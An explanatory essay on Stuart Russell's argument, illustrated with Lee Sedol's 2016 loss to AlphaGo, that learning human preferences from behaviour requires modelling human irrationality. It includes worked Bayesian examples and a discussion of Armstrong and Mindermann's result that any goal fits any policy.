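# Did Lee Sedol Want to Lose? Stuart Russell on Irrationality and Inferring Preferences

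## Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo and Russell's argument from it

In March 2016 the South Korean professional Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, lost a five-game match to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the defeat in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to argue that a machine that learns what people want by watching what they do needs some model of how they fall short of their own aims. Lee played moves that lost, so a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would wrongly conclude that he wanted to lose.

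The point matters to Russell because his proposal for safe AI depends on it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, quotes its three principles: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A preference here is a person's ranking of outcomes by how much they want them. For a Go player, that mostly means ranking winning above losing. But people make many mistakes, and a mistake can look exactly like an attempt to get what they want.

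### The match

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points, called komi. Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, listed the match terms in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*: Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5, no handicap, and two hours for each player followed by three 60-second overtime periods. The winner would receive $1 million. AlphaGo won four games to one, and all five games ended in resignation.

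| Game | Date (March 2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

The organisers had planned to assign colours at random for the fifth game. Lee asked to play Black, because he had just won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed. Lee lost that game, so three of his four losses were as Black.

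AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of Game 4, the game that Go players remember. Then Lee played move 78. Google later put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis posted during the game, in messages that techyes reproduces, that AlphaGo had made a mistake with its reply at move 79 and that its assessment of the position did not reflect the mistake until move 87. Later it played some strange moves that lost it more points, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), and it resigned after move 180.

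When AlphaGo lost a game to Lee, nobody concluded that it had wanted to lose. Hassabis told the press that his team would work out why it had made so many mistakes. He could assume they were mistakes because DeepMind had built the program to win. A machine observing Lee has no design document that states his goals, so it can't assume that his losing moves were mistakes.

In game 2, spectators had made the opposite mistake. AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it was a blunder. But DeepMind had designed AlphaGo to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points. Move 167 may therefore have been perfectly sound as an attempt to win, even though it was a poor way to win by a lot. Whether a move counts as an error depends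 on the goal one ascribes to the player, which is a good part of why it is hard to infer goals from moves.

### Wants, moves and the process in between

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the technical name for inferring goals from behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which programmers supply the goal and the program learns how to achieve it. In AlphaGo's case, the program played against versions of itself thousands of times and learned from its mistakes, according to Google DeepMind.

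Four terms make this exact. A *reward function* is a preference written as numbers, one for each situation and action. For a Go player who cares only about the result, it could give 1 to whatever action completes a win and 0 to everything else. A *policy* is the full rule saying what an agent does in every situation. Lee's policy would specify a move for each of the more than 10^170 legal positions on the board, of which the match put only about five hundred before him. Between the two stands the *planner*, the process, good or bad, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. Lee's planner included his reading of future moves, his trained sense of good shape, and whatever the clock did to both. With R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy,

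π = p(R).

An observer sees a small part of π and wants R. To get there the observer has to suppose something about p.

The simplest supposition is *perfect rationality*, meaning that the person always chooses an action that best serves their preferences, with no limit on calculation. In Go this would mean following every line of play to its end, which neither a human player nor AlphaGo comes close to doing. The British Go Association reports that Hassabis gave AlphaGo's speed as 10,000 positions a second. At that rate, it would examine 72 million positions in a two-hour allotment. The realistic standard for both players is *bounded rationality*, which means choosing as well as limited time, memory and calculation allow. A boundedly rational player can be the best in the world and still misjudge a position that a perfectly rational player would not.

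According to Shah, work on inverse reinforcement learning has typically made the assumption Russell criticizes, that the person being observed acts optimally. A common weaker assumption is noisy rationality, in which people are more likely to choose better actions and make serious errors less often. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) agrees with Russell that designers should not build machines that assume perfect rationality in others, because people demonstrably reason in irrational ways.

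### The argument in the book and on the podcast

In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* (pp. 232–233), Russell writes that Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and that AlphaGo could detect this in some cases. He argues that AlphaGo could reasonably infer that Lee wanted to win but had computational limits that kept him from always finding the right move, and that it would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. To learn Lee's preferences, a machine therefore has to understand something of the mental process behind his moves, and it "cannot assume he is rational".

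Russell explains in note 35 to the chapter that the machine needs a model of how preferences generate behaviour at the level of "software", not neurons. For Lee, this would mean knowing roughly how many moves ahead he reads, which candidate moves occur to him, and how his judgement changes when he has 60 seconds left. This is a good deal less demanding than it first sounds, though nobody has a complete model of this kind for a Go professional, let alone for people in general.

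Russell made the argument on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* on 8 October 2019. He was "pretty sure" that Lee wanted to win, but Lee "couldn't calculate the winning move". Russell said that if you watch Lee and assume he is perfectly rational, "the only explanation is that he wanted to lose". The speaker in Edge's *Humans* makes the same point with a different example. A superintelligent system trying to work out what the people around it want would see that they have not found a cure for cancer, and it should attribute this to their cognitive limits, not to a lack of interest.

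Other top players still share Lee's limits. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but Frank Lantz reports that Shin played with a two-stone handicap, roughly an extra move at the start, and still lost the first game. Shin also had more time to think. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he was given these advantages because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

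Lee's defeat is a clear example of failure to calculate, which is only one way people depart from perfect rationality. On the podcast, Russell added short-sightedness, weakness of will, and things people do in anger and later regret. He thinks the largest departure is that people choose within layers of earlier commitments. He kept answering questions instead of trading stocks on his phone because he had agreed to record the episode, and he had agreed to that because he had written the book. In the middle of game 3, Lee was likewise choosing among Go moves, not among everything else he could have done in Seoul that Saturday afternoon. An observer who missed this would infer far too much about his preferences from what he did not do.

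### Why at least one move must have lost

Russell's premise is that Lee played a losing move, meaning a move that turns a position won under perfect play into a lost one. Losing a game does not establish this, because a player who starts from a theoretically lost position can play without error and still lose to a strong enough opponent. Commentators can suggest possible losing moves, as David Ormerod did on the site Go Game Guru when he picked out Lee's move 129 in game 1, but that is an expert's judgement. AlphaGo's evaluations were also estimates, and in game 4 they did not reflect its own blunder until eight moves later.

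Setting aside the rare games that a referee voids because the same positions keep recurring, the rules of the match imply that one colour wins under perfect play. Under Chinese rules the two sides' scores differ by a whole number of points before komi is added, so a komi of 7.5 rules out a draw and every finished game is a win for Black or White. An earlier position is won for the player whose turn it is if at least one move leads to a position won for that player, and otherwise it is won for the opponent. Working backwards from the finished games, this rule assigns a winner to every position, including the empty board.

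Lee lost with both colours, so the argument works whichever colour that is. If it is White, then Lee, who had White in game 2, started that game in a winning position and lost. AlphaGo cannot have taken the win from him, because when Lee is winning and it is AlphaGo's turn, every move it has leads to another winning position for Lee. Lee must therefore have made a losing move himself. (If he resigned while still winning, the resignation was the losing move.) If it is Black, the same reasoning shows that Lee made a losing move in each of games 1, 3 and 5.

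So Russell's premise is true. Lee made at least one losing move, and at least three if Black is the winning colour. The proof does not show which moves they were. If White is the winning colour, Ormerod's move 129 was a losing move only if AlphaGo had already lost its advantage. To learn from a particular move, a machine would have to rely on estimates, which is presumably why Russell wrote that AlphaGo could detect such moves in some cases but not all.

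### What perfect rationality would imply about Lee

Suppose a machine assumes that Lee was perfectly rational and finds a move with which he gave up a winning position. Another move would have kept the win, and a perfectly rational player who preferred winning to losing would have found and played it. Since Lee didn't, the machine can conclude that winning was not what he wanted most.

Russell's "only explanation" is slightly too strong, because a rational Lee could have played losing moves without wanting to lose. He may have been indifferent. If his reward function gives 0 to every outcome, every move serves it equally well, including losing moves. Or he may have cared only about learning how AlphaGo responds, in which case he could rationally throw away a won game to find out. This last possibility is not far-fetched, since commentators whom Hassabis quotes thought that Lee had spent the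 first two games looking for a weakness in the program, and that he had tried a few varied moves near the end of game 3 to understand it better.

Lee's win in Game 4 makes the problem worse. A Go player can resign at any turn, so a perfectly rational player who wanted to lose would never win. The machine must therefore rule out a wish to lose that game, just as it ruled out a wish to win in at least one of the others. If Lee's preferences stayed the same throughout the match, the machine must conclude that he was indifferent to the result or had some goal unconnected with it. It could maintain that he wanted to lose only by assuming that he changed his mind between games.

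The assumption of perfect rationality still fails, because the other answers it allows about what Lee wanted are also wrong. Before the match he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. After two defeats he promised to do his best to win at least one game, and after the third he apologised for disappointing people. When he finally won he was jubilant, and told reporters, "I would not trade it for anything else in the world" (Fortune, 2016). He then asked to play the colour with which a win would mean more. Words and smiles are also behaviour, and Russell counts them as evidence, although he and the researcher Stuart Armstrong disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that all such evidence misleads.

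The slip in Russell's wording changes which false belief the machine forms, but the harm is much the same. If asked to help Lee, a machine that inferred he wanted to lose would steer him towards bad moves, while one that inferred he was indifferent to the result would have no reason to point out the winning move it had found.

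## A player who errs and a player who wants to lose: a worked example

Nobody knows the true value of most of Lee's moves, so this example uses an invented player to make exact calculation possible. In every position he has two moves. The better one gives him a 0.6 chance of winning and the worse one a 0.4 chance. The result is uncertain after either move because neither he nor his opponent will play perfectly afterwards. A machine that observes his moves is given these figures and compares two hypotheses, that he wants to win and that he wants to lose. If he wants to win, a move's value to him is its chance of winning. If he wants to lose, its value is its chance of losing, so the better move is worth 0.4 to him and the worse one 0.6. The machine starts by assigning the two hypotheses equal probability.

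Suppose first that the machine assumes the player is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational player who wants to win never picks the worse move, so a worse move has zero probability under that hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed move under that hypothesis. One bad move therefore reduces the probability of "wants to win" to zero, and no amount of good play afterwards can raise it. One good move does the same to "wants to lose". Every human player makes both kinds of move, so the machine ends up ruling out both hypotheses.

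### Noisy rationality

The usual repair is noisy rationality, which makes better moves more likely without making them certain:

P(move) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each value by the total over all available moves makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the rationality constant, sets how reliably the player finds the better move. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows without limit he approaches perfect rationality.

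With only two moves, the formula depends on nothing but the difference between their values:

P(better move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference))

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses this two-option form to infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. It describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making. For the invented player the difference is 0.2, so with β = 10 he picks the better move 88 per cent of the time if he wants to win. Larger errors are much rarer. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.1, he would pick the worse move about once in 3,000 tries.

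This formula can be justified in two ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if an observer knows only how far a person falls short of the best choice on average, the formula gives the distribution that fits this shortfall and assumes nothing further about how the person chooses. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another derivation, in which a person starts out indifferent between the options and has limited energy for finding out which is good. This roughly describes a Go player under a time limit.

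A player who wants to win is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to make the better move as one who wants to lose (0.88 against 0.12). Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each better move adds 2 to the machine's log-odds of "wants to win" over "wants to lose", and each worse move subtracts 2.

If the player makes 95 good moves and 5 bad ones, the total is 2 × 95 − 2 × 5 = +180, or odds of about 10^78 to 1 that he wants to win. The five bad moves together lower the total by 10, whereas under perfect rationality any one of them would have ruled out his wanting to win.

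### Where the noisy model fails

The same player now faces 20 positions in which the bad move looks better to anyone who reads only a few moves ahead. It might capture three stones immediately but lose ten stones eight moves later. The true chances are still 0.6 and 0.4, but he plays the bad move 18 times out of 20. The noisy model gives 2 × 2 − 2 × 18 = −32, or odds of nearly 80 trillion to 1 that he wants to lose.

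Choosing a different β does not help. The score on these positions is −3.2 × β, so a lower β brings it closer to zero but can never make it positive. Adding a fixed rate of blunders helps little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the formula 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. On the traps, that model gives a score of about −27. Both versions treat errors as random slips, but this player's errors have a common cause. He goes wrong nine times in ten, whereas a player who chose every move at random would go wrong only half the time.

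*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes letting β vary with how reliable each choice is likely to be. A machine that could recognise the traps might set β to zero there, and the score would be zero too. This is an improvement, since the machine would no longer believe something false, but it would also learn nothing from 20 moves that carry a good deal of information.

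The mistake is dangerous because a machine that checked its conclusion against the data would find an almost perfect fit. With β = 10, a player who wanted to lose would make the bad move in about 17.6 of the 20 positions, and the actual player made it in 18.

Positions of this kind are common in real play, at least in chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) analysed 50 complete grandmaster games, comparing a search 2 moves deep with one 8 moves deep. In 52 per cent of the games, there was at least one position where the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move. The grandmasters did not necessarily go wrong in these positions, but a player who read too shallowly could have.

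### A model of shallow reading

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recommends studying the major ways in which people depart from rationality and working out how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows them. For this player the departure is easy to describe. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) sets out the general method: a player follows the possible continuations to a limited depth, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works backwards to choose a move. The shallow-reading model keeps the noisy formula and puts in the value that a move appears to have at that depth:

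P(move) ∝ exp(β × apparent value)

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly replaces the true reward with the person's current estimate of it, which converges on the true reward as the person learns. The estimate of a Go player who reads only a few moves ahead might not converge, because he can play for years without reading any deeper.

Suppose that in the trap positions the apparent chances are the reverse of the true ones, 0.6 for the bad move and 0.4 for the good one. A shallow reader who wants to win then chooses the bad move 88 per cent of the time, and one who wants to lose chooses it 12 per cent of the time. Every sign in the sum flips, so the same 18 errors now give +32 in favour of "wants to win".

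Go programs make such errors too, and nobody suspects them of wanting to lose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) examined games that the program KataGo lost to opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses, and identified the last move at which it could still have won. In 8 of 10 such positions, KataGo found a winning move when it had 500,000 visits, the unit of search effort. In 5 other positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. More search therefore prevents many blunders, but some come from misjudging the positions where the search ends. A machine that modelled only how deeply a player searches would misinterpret those blunders.

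### Four hypotheses

The comparison so far has been unfair, because someone told the machine how the player reads. A machine watching a stranger would have to infer both what he wants and how deeply he reads. Two possible goals and two possible depths give four hypotheses. The table shows how each one scores against "wants to win, reads shallowly", first on the 20 traps and then on 80 easy positions, where the better move looks better at any depth. He makes 76 good moves and 4 bad ones in the easy positions.

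| Hypothesis | 20 traps | 80 easy positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, reads shallowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants to win, reads deeply | −32 | 0 | −32 |
| Wants to lose, reads deeply | 0 | −144 | −144 |
| Wants to lose, reads shallowly | −32 | −144 | −176 |

In the traps, a player who wants to lose and sees everything chooses the bad move 88 per cent of the time, because he knows it is bad. A player who wants to win but sees little chooses it equally often, because he thinks it is good. We therefore can't tell the two players apart from their choices in traps, even if we observe another thousand.

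The easy positions break the tie. Depth makes no difference there, so a player who wanted to lose would mostly play the bad move, and this one hardly ever does. The margin is 2 × (76 − 4) = 144. His ordinary, competent moves in these positions show what he was trying to do in the traps.

Even the plain noisy model infers the right goal from all 100 positions. It includes only the two deep readers, and "wants to win" beats "wants to lose" by 144 − 32 = 112. Its mistake about the traps leads to the wrong goal only when traps make up most of the evidence. This could easily happen when someone studies a defeat, because they look at the positions where the game was lost, and these are likely to be the hard ones.

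The verdict also depends on which hypotheses are considered. A fifth player might read deeply, but want to win from easy positions and lose from traps. He would make every choice with the same probability as the shallow reader who wants to win, so his score would also be 0. The 100 moves can't distinguish between these two players, even though the fifth seems absurd. Ruling him out takes an assumption about people, such as Russell's minimal rationality, the idea that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. It also takes some reason to think that their goals don't change whenever the position gets difficult.

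### Mistaking a preference for an error

A machine that allows for human error can also mistake something a person really wants for an error. In note 16 to chapter 8, Russell gives the example of a robot, Robbie, trying to learn how much a woman, Harriet, values paperclips and staples. A paperclip and a staple together are worth a dollar to her, and her true value for a paperclip is 12 cents. But Robbie starts out certain that it lies between 25 and 75 cents.

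Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. Her refusal is sensible, since the four paperclips are worth 48 cents to her and the staple is worth 88. But Robbie assumes that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents to her, and even at 25 cents she would be turning down a dollar's worth of paperclips to keep a 75-cent staple. So he concludes that she has made a mistake.

He then asks which value makes the slip most likely. At 25 cents, her refusal costs her 25 cents. At 30 cents, the paperclips would be worth $1.20 and the staple 70 cents, so refusing would cost her 50 cents. Noisy rationality makes smaller errors more likely, so the refusal counts in favour of 25 cents. Russell gives no β for this, but if β is 10 per dollar, the probability of a refusal is about 7.6 per cent at 25 cents and 0.67 per cent at 30. Harriet's refusals show him that he is wrong, but each one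 makes him more certain of 25 cents, multiplying its odds over 30 cents by about 11. After five refusals, the odds are about 190,000 to 1.

If he had allowed for 12 cents, one refusal would have strongly favoured it, because at that value she would refuse 98 per cent of the time. Russell concludes that a machine should give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. It should even allow that Harriet might pay to get rid of her staples. He admits that this is harder when the machine doesn't know everything she might care about.

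This case at least has a warning sign that the traps lacked. If Harriet valued paperclips at 25 cents, she would accept the offer more than nine times in ten, but she never does. Robbie could notice that his best hypothesis predicts her behaviour terribly. Applying Bayes' rule won't show him this, because it only compares the hypotheses he already has.

### AlphaGo's endgame

People watching AlphaGo had the same difficulty. When it was ahead late in a game, it often gave up points a human would have kept, and commentators called these moves mistakes. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, China, wrote that professionals had noticed that it tended to play slowly when ahead. A machine that assumed AlphaGo wanted as many points as possible would have attributed this to weak endgame play.

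As with move 167 against Lee, AlphaGo was probably playing for its chance of winning, not its margin. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, notes that the only reward in the game comes at the end, for a win or a loss, so a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty. According to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World-Top 'Go' Player*, Hassabis said after the Ke Jie game that AlphaGo was not mainly trying to win by large margins.

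There was also direct evidence that AlphaGo could count. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, the professional Fan Hui, who wrote commentaries on its games for DeepMind, describes a 69-move variation that AlphaGo predicted in a game against itself. He considered the variation nearly optimal. A player who can predict such a variation is unlikely to be losing points because the endgame is too hard.

However, some moves are mistakes even when we know the player's goal. In the same game, AlphaGo's move 126 lost territory and gained nothing in return. Fan considered the explanation that AlphaGo likes to keep things simple, but still decided that the move was a mistake.

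Russell explains that once AlphaGo calculates that its opponent can force a win, it picks moves more or less at random, because it assumes the opponent will play perfectly and every move will lose. It doesn't set traps or hope for a blunder, as a human player would. At other times it miscalculates and loses. Russell asks in what sense such a program wants to win, since a program built only to make the game exciting for the other player might choose the same moves.

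## Garry Kasparov with reversed goals: why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Russell tried out an argument he does not believe. Garry Kasparov, world chess champion in the 1990s, shook his fists in triumph when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. Russell argued that it is still logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game. His decisions would have to be so perverse that he kept playing the best move while trying to lose. Winning would have made him unhappy, but his attempts to look unhappy would also have gone wrong, so he looked delighted.

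Neither more games nor an interview would refute the hypothesis that Kasparov wants to lose but does the opposite of what he intends. The reversal covers everything he does, including what he says. If a reporter asked whether he wanted to win, he would try to say no and end up saying yes.

Russell called this an old idea in philosophy and linked it to Donald Davidson's *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what a stranger's sentences mean without a dictionary or any knowledge of what the stranger believes. If the stranger utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, he probably means that it is raining, but he might mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. An observer can defend any translation by assuming strange enough beliefs, just as an observer of Kasparov can defend any goal by assuming strange enough decision-making. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under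 which the interpreter should prefer a reading that makes the speaker mostly right.

### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann stated the puzzle mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings in 2018. They suppose that an observer already knows a person's entire policy π, so further watching can add nothing. The observer then looks for a planner p and a reward function R that are *compatible* with the policy, meaning that p(R) = π. Each compatible pair is a *decomposition* of the policy.

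Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Lee's moves are therefore compatible with wanting to win, wanting to lose, or wanting the white stones to form a nice pattern.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged, so nobody can tell from choices whether a win is worth 1 or 2 to Lee, but his ranking of outcomes is the same either way. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees the person act in enough different environments. This one doesn't. To treat behaviour as evidence about R, a machine needs the probability of the behaviour given R, which is a sum over all possible planners:

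P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner. The machine in the worked example could do its calculations only because someone had given it a short list of players. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone.

Guessing wrong can lead to very bad results. *Regret* is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the chosen policy earns, both measured by what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible. Suppose a machine can help a player either win or lose, and the result is worth 1 to him if he wants it and −1 if he doesn't. The worst possible regret is 2. A machine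 that doesn't know which he wants can toss a coin, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. Favouring either result would increase its regret if he wanted the other.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose between them with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits. A planner that makes Lee's moves whatever he wants seems contrived enough for this rule to exclude. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong writes that he at first thought simplicity might help.

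The problem comes from three *degenerate*, or trivially extreme, pairs. One uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and another uses the negative of that planner, which takes the action with the lowest. The table shows all three for a player who makes winning moves in easy positions and losing moves in hard ones, alongside the sensible explanation and its reversal.

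| Player | Reward function | Planner | Moves that count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Winning is good | Picks what looks best after a shallow search | Those in hard positions |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the reward function | None |
| Wants exactly these moves | 1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other | Greedy | None |
| Wants anything but these moves | −1 for each move he makes, 0 for any other | Negative of greedy | All |
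| Reversed | Losing is good | Picks what looks worst for that goal after a shallow search | Those in easy positions |

All five players make the same moves. The reversed player is Russell's Kasparov, and any pair of planner and reward function can be reversed in the same way. Given a reward function R, the planner −p does what p would do given −R, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If we only want to predict the player's moves, it doesn't matter which explanation we use. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, so a physicist could calculate with either theory. But a machine designed to help the player has to choose an explanation. It would show the sensible player the winning moves in hard positions, not interfere when the player who wants exactly these moves is losing,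 and try to stop the reversed player from winning.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. In a compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so adding a line or two to a program for the pair makes it a program for the policy. The shortest program for a compatible pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs need programs only slightly longer than the policy's, because one more line turns the policy's program into a planner that ignores its input, and a few more lines turn it into a reward function that gives 1 to the policy's own moves and 0 to all others.

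Reversing both a player's goal and the instruction for choosing moves adds at most two minus signs to the player's description. In a game it may add no length, since "lose" is as short a goal as "win", and "take the lowest" is as short an instruction as "take the highest".

These results depend somewhat on the programming language. In a rigged language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible pair, making it the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take only short programs, as they do in ordinary languages.

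Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If running time also counts, the indifferent player is unaffected, because his planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a hybrid player who is indifferent in some positions and wants exactly the moves he makes in the others could still meet that requirement.

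### The part that is still a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex (Conjecture 9), and they offer three arguments for it.

They first point out that human error is intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who picks one sensible pair therefore has to make choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Finally, people have studied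 human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating goals from errors.

The first argument shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people pursue goals with limited minds, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by combining those goals with those limits. Each degenerate pair needs a program for the policy, so it would then contain the sensible pair, which would be among the simplest pairs.

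Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this possibility is the last column of the table. A sensible pair determines how far each choice falls short in every situation, while for a degenerate pair the shortfall is always the same. Unless some short program can compute these shortfalls from the behaviour alone, the sensible pair has to be longer than the degenerate one. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence for the conjecture. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed Kasparov, because he is about as simple as the sensible one.

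### Russell's reply

Russell argues that explanations like the reversed Kasparov make the word "preference" meaningless. If Kasparov always worked his way to a position where he could checkmate in one move, and then resigned, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Similarly, if people offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill always take the bill, it would be "daft" to say that they prefer the coal but are too stupid to choose it. Both judgements assume minimal rationality, since the choice is obvious in each case. A machine can learn from the obvious cases and work back to the harder ones, as easy positions broke the tie in the worked example.

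This rules out a Kasparov who secretly wants to lose. Resigning is the most obvious way to lose, and he could do it on any turn without calculating anything, yet he goes on to deliver checkmate. The same reasoning also rules out a Kasparov who wants to play any move except the ones he plays. Any other move would raise his reward from −1 to 0, but he never makes one.

The indifferent player is harder to rule out. No option is better than another for him, so he never misses an obvious choice. But his planner would make the same moves whatever he wanted, and would take the $1,000 bill even for someone who loved coal. Minimal rationality excludes him if it covers how people would choose under any goals, not just the ones they have. Even then, someone could design a planner that chooses sensibly when there is something to prefer and makes these same moves when there isn't. Russell avoids this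 problem by assuming that people who consistently take the bill prefer it, and aren't just taking it out of habit.

The player who wants exactly the moves he made passes every version of the test, because he always takes the option he likes best, which in hard positions is the losing move. To exclude him, we must also assume that goals concern outcomes, such as who wins, and not the moves themselves. This is reasonable for Go, but it is not true of people in general. Someone who keeps a promise to their own disadvantage may care about keeping it, not only about the result. The assumption also fails to exclude the player in the worked example who wanted to win from easy positions and lose from traps, since those are outcomes too.

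Another option is to require that a goal be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that limiting the reward function's complexity wouldn't be enough, because the indifferent player's reward function is as simple as possible. Vanessa Kosoy, whose *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothetical protocol for learning and acting on a user's values, has proposed a measure that also considers how well the policy serves the goal. Roughly, a policy is strongly goal-directed if there is a goal for which every policy that does at least as well takes much longer to describe than the goal.

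None of the strange explanations does well on this measure. If the player wants exactly the moves he makes, describing his goal means describing every move, so the goal is no shorter to describe than the play itself. An indifferent player would be satisfied with any policy, including the shortest one. A player who wanted to lose could resign at once, a very short policy that loses every game, so neither goal explains Kasparov's play well.

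Such a measure may favour goals that are too simple. Commenting on the reposted version of Armstrong's essay, one reader proposed a similar rule, then noticed that it tends to find simple intermediate goals instead of the real one. For a Go player, it might identify capturing stones as the goal.

### How much has to be assumed

In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong grants that what other people want is obvious most of the time. He is interested in how people can tell, because the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. If two spectators agree that Lee wanted to win, they can't have learned it from his behaviour alone. They must also share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and minimal rationality is one of them.

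Even calling a move "obvious" requires a judgement about the planner's ability. Checkmate in one move is obvious to Kasparov, but not to a child who learned the rules yesterday. A machine that applied Russell's test without allowing for this difference could conclude that a child who missed the checkmate wanted to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example close to Russell's test. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat it, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. In practice, they note, we could find out which she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's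 cards. Then the choice would be obvious, though we'd still be making many normative assumptions about her.

Reading Alice's mind might help too. If her decision procedure calculated the odds from the cards, she would seem to want the money. But we would have to know that the part we think calculates the odds really does. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* includes a simpler case, a device that presses one button until someone operates a switch, and then presses another. We know the device's whole program, but it is consistent with the switch overriding what the device wants, freeing it from a constraint, or changing what it wants.

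A reader of the reposted essay challenged Armstrong with an argument much like Russell's. That morning, the reader had used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this was enough to reject the idea that he had wanted to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular strange goal is easy to reject. But a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and he thinks a few obvious rules won't exclude them all. The reader was not convinced, and asked why a reasonable set of examples shouldn't be good enough.

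Russell told the podcast, "I don't think we radically disagree", and called the difference one of emphasis. That seems right about the logic, since he also accepts that a machine needs assumptions. But the two sides do differ on how much a few modest assumptions can establish. Russell's are enough to show that Lee wanted to win, but they are less useful when people disagree about which choice is the mistake. In one comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a hypothetical machine concludes that people want heroin, because anyone who tried it would behave as if they wanted it, and that their refusal to try it is an error. Minimal rationality gives no clear answer here, because refusing is the obvious choice before trying heroin, while taking more may be the obvious choice afterwards.

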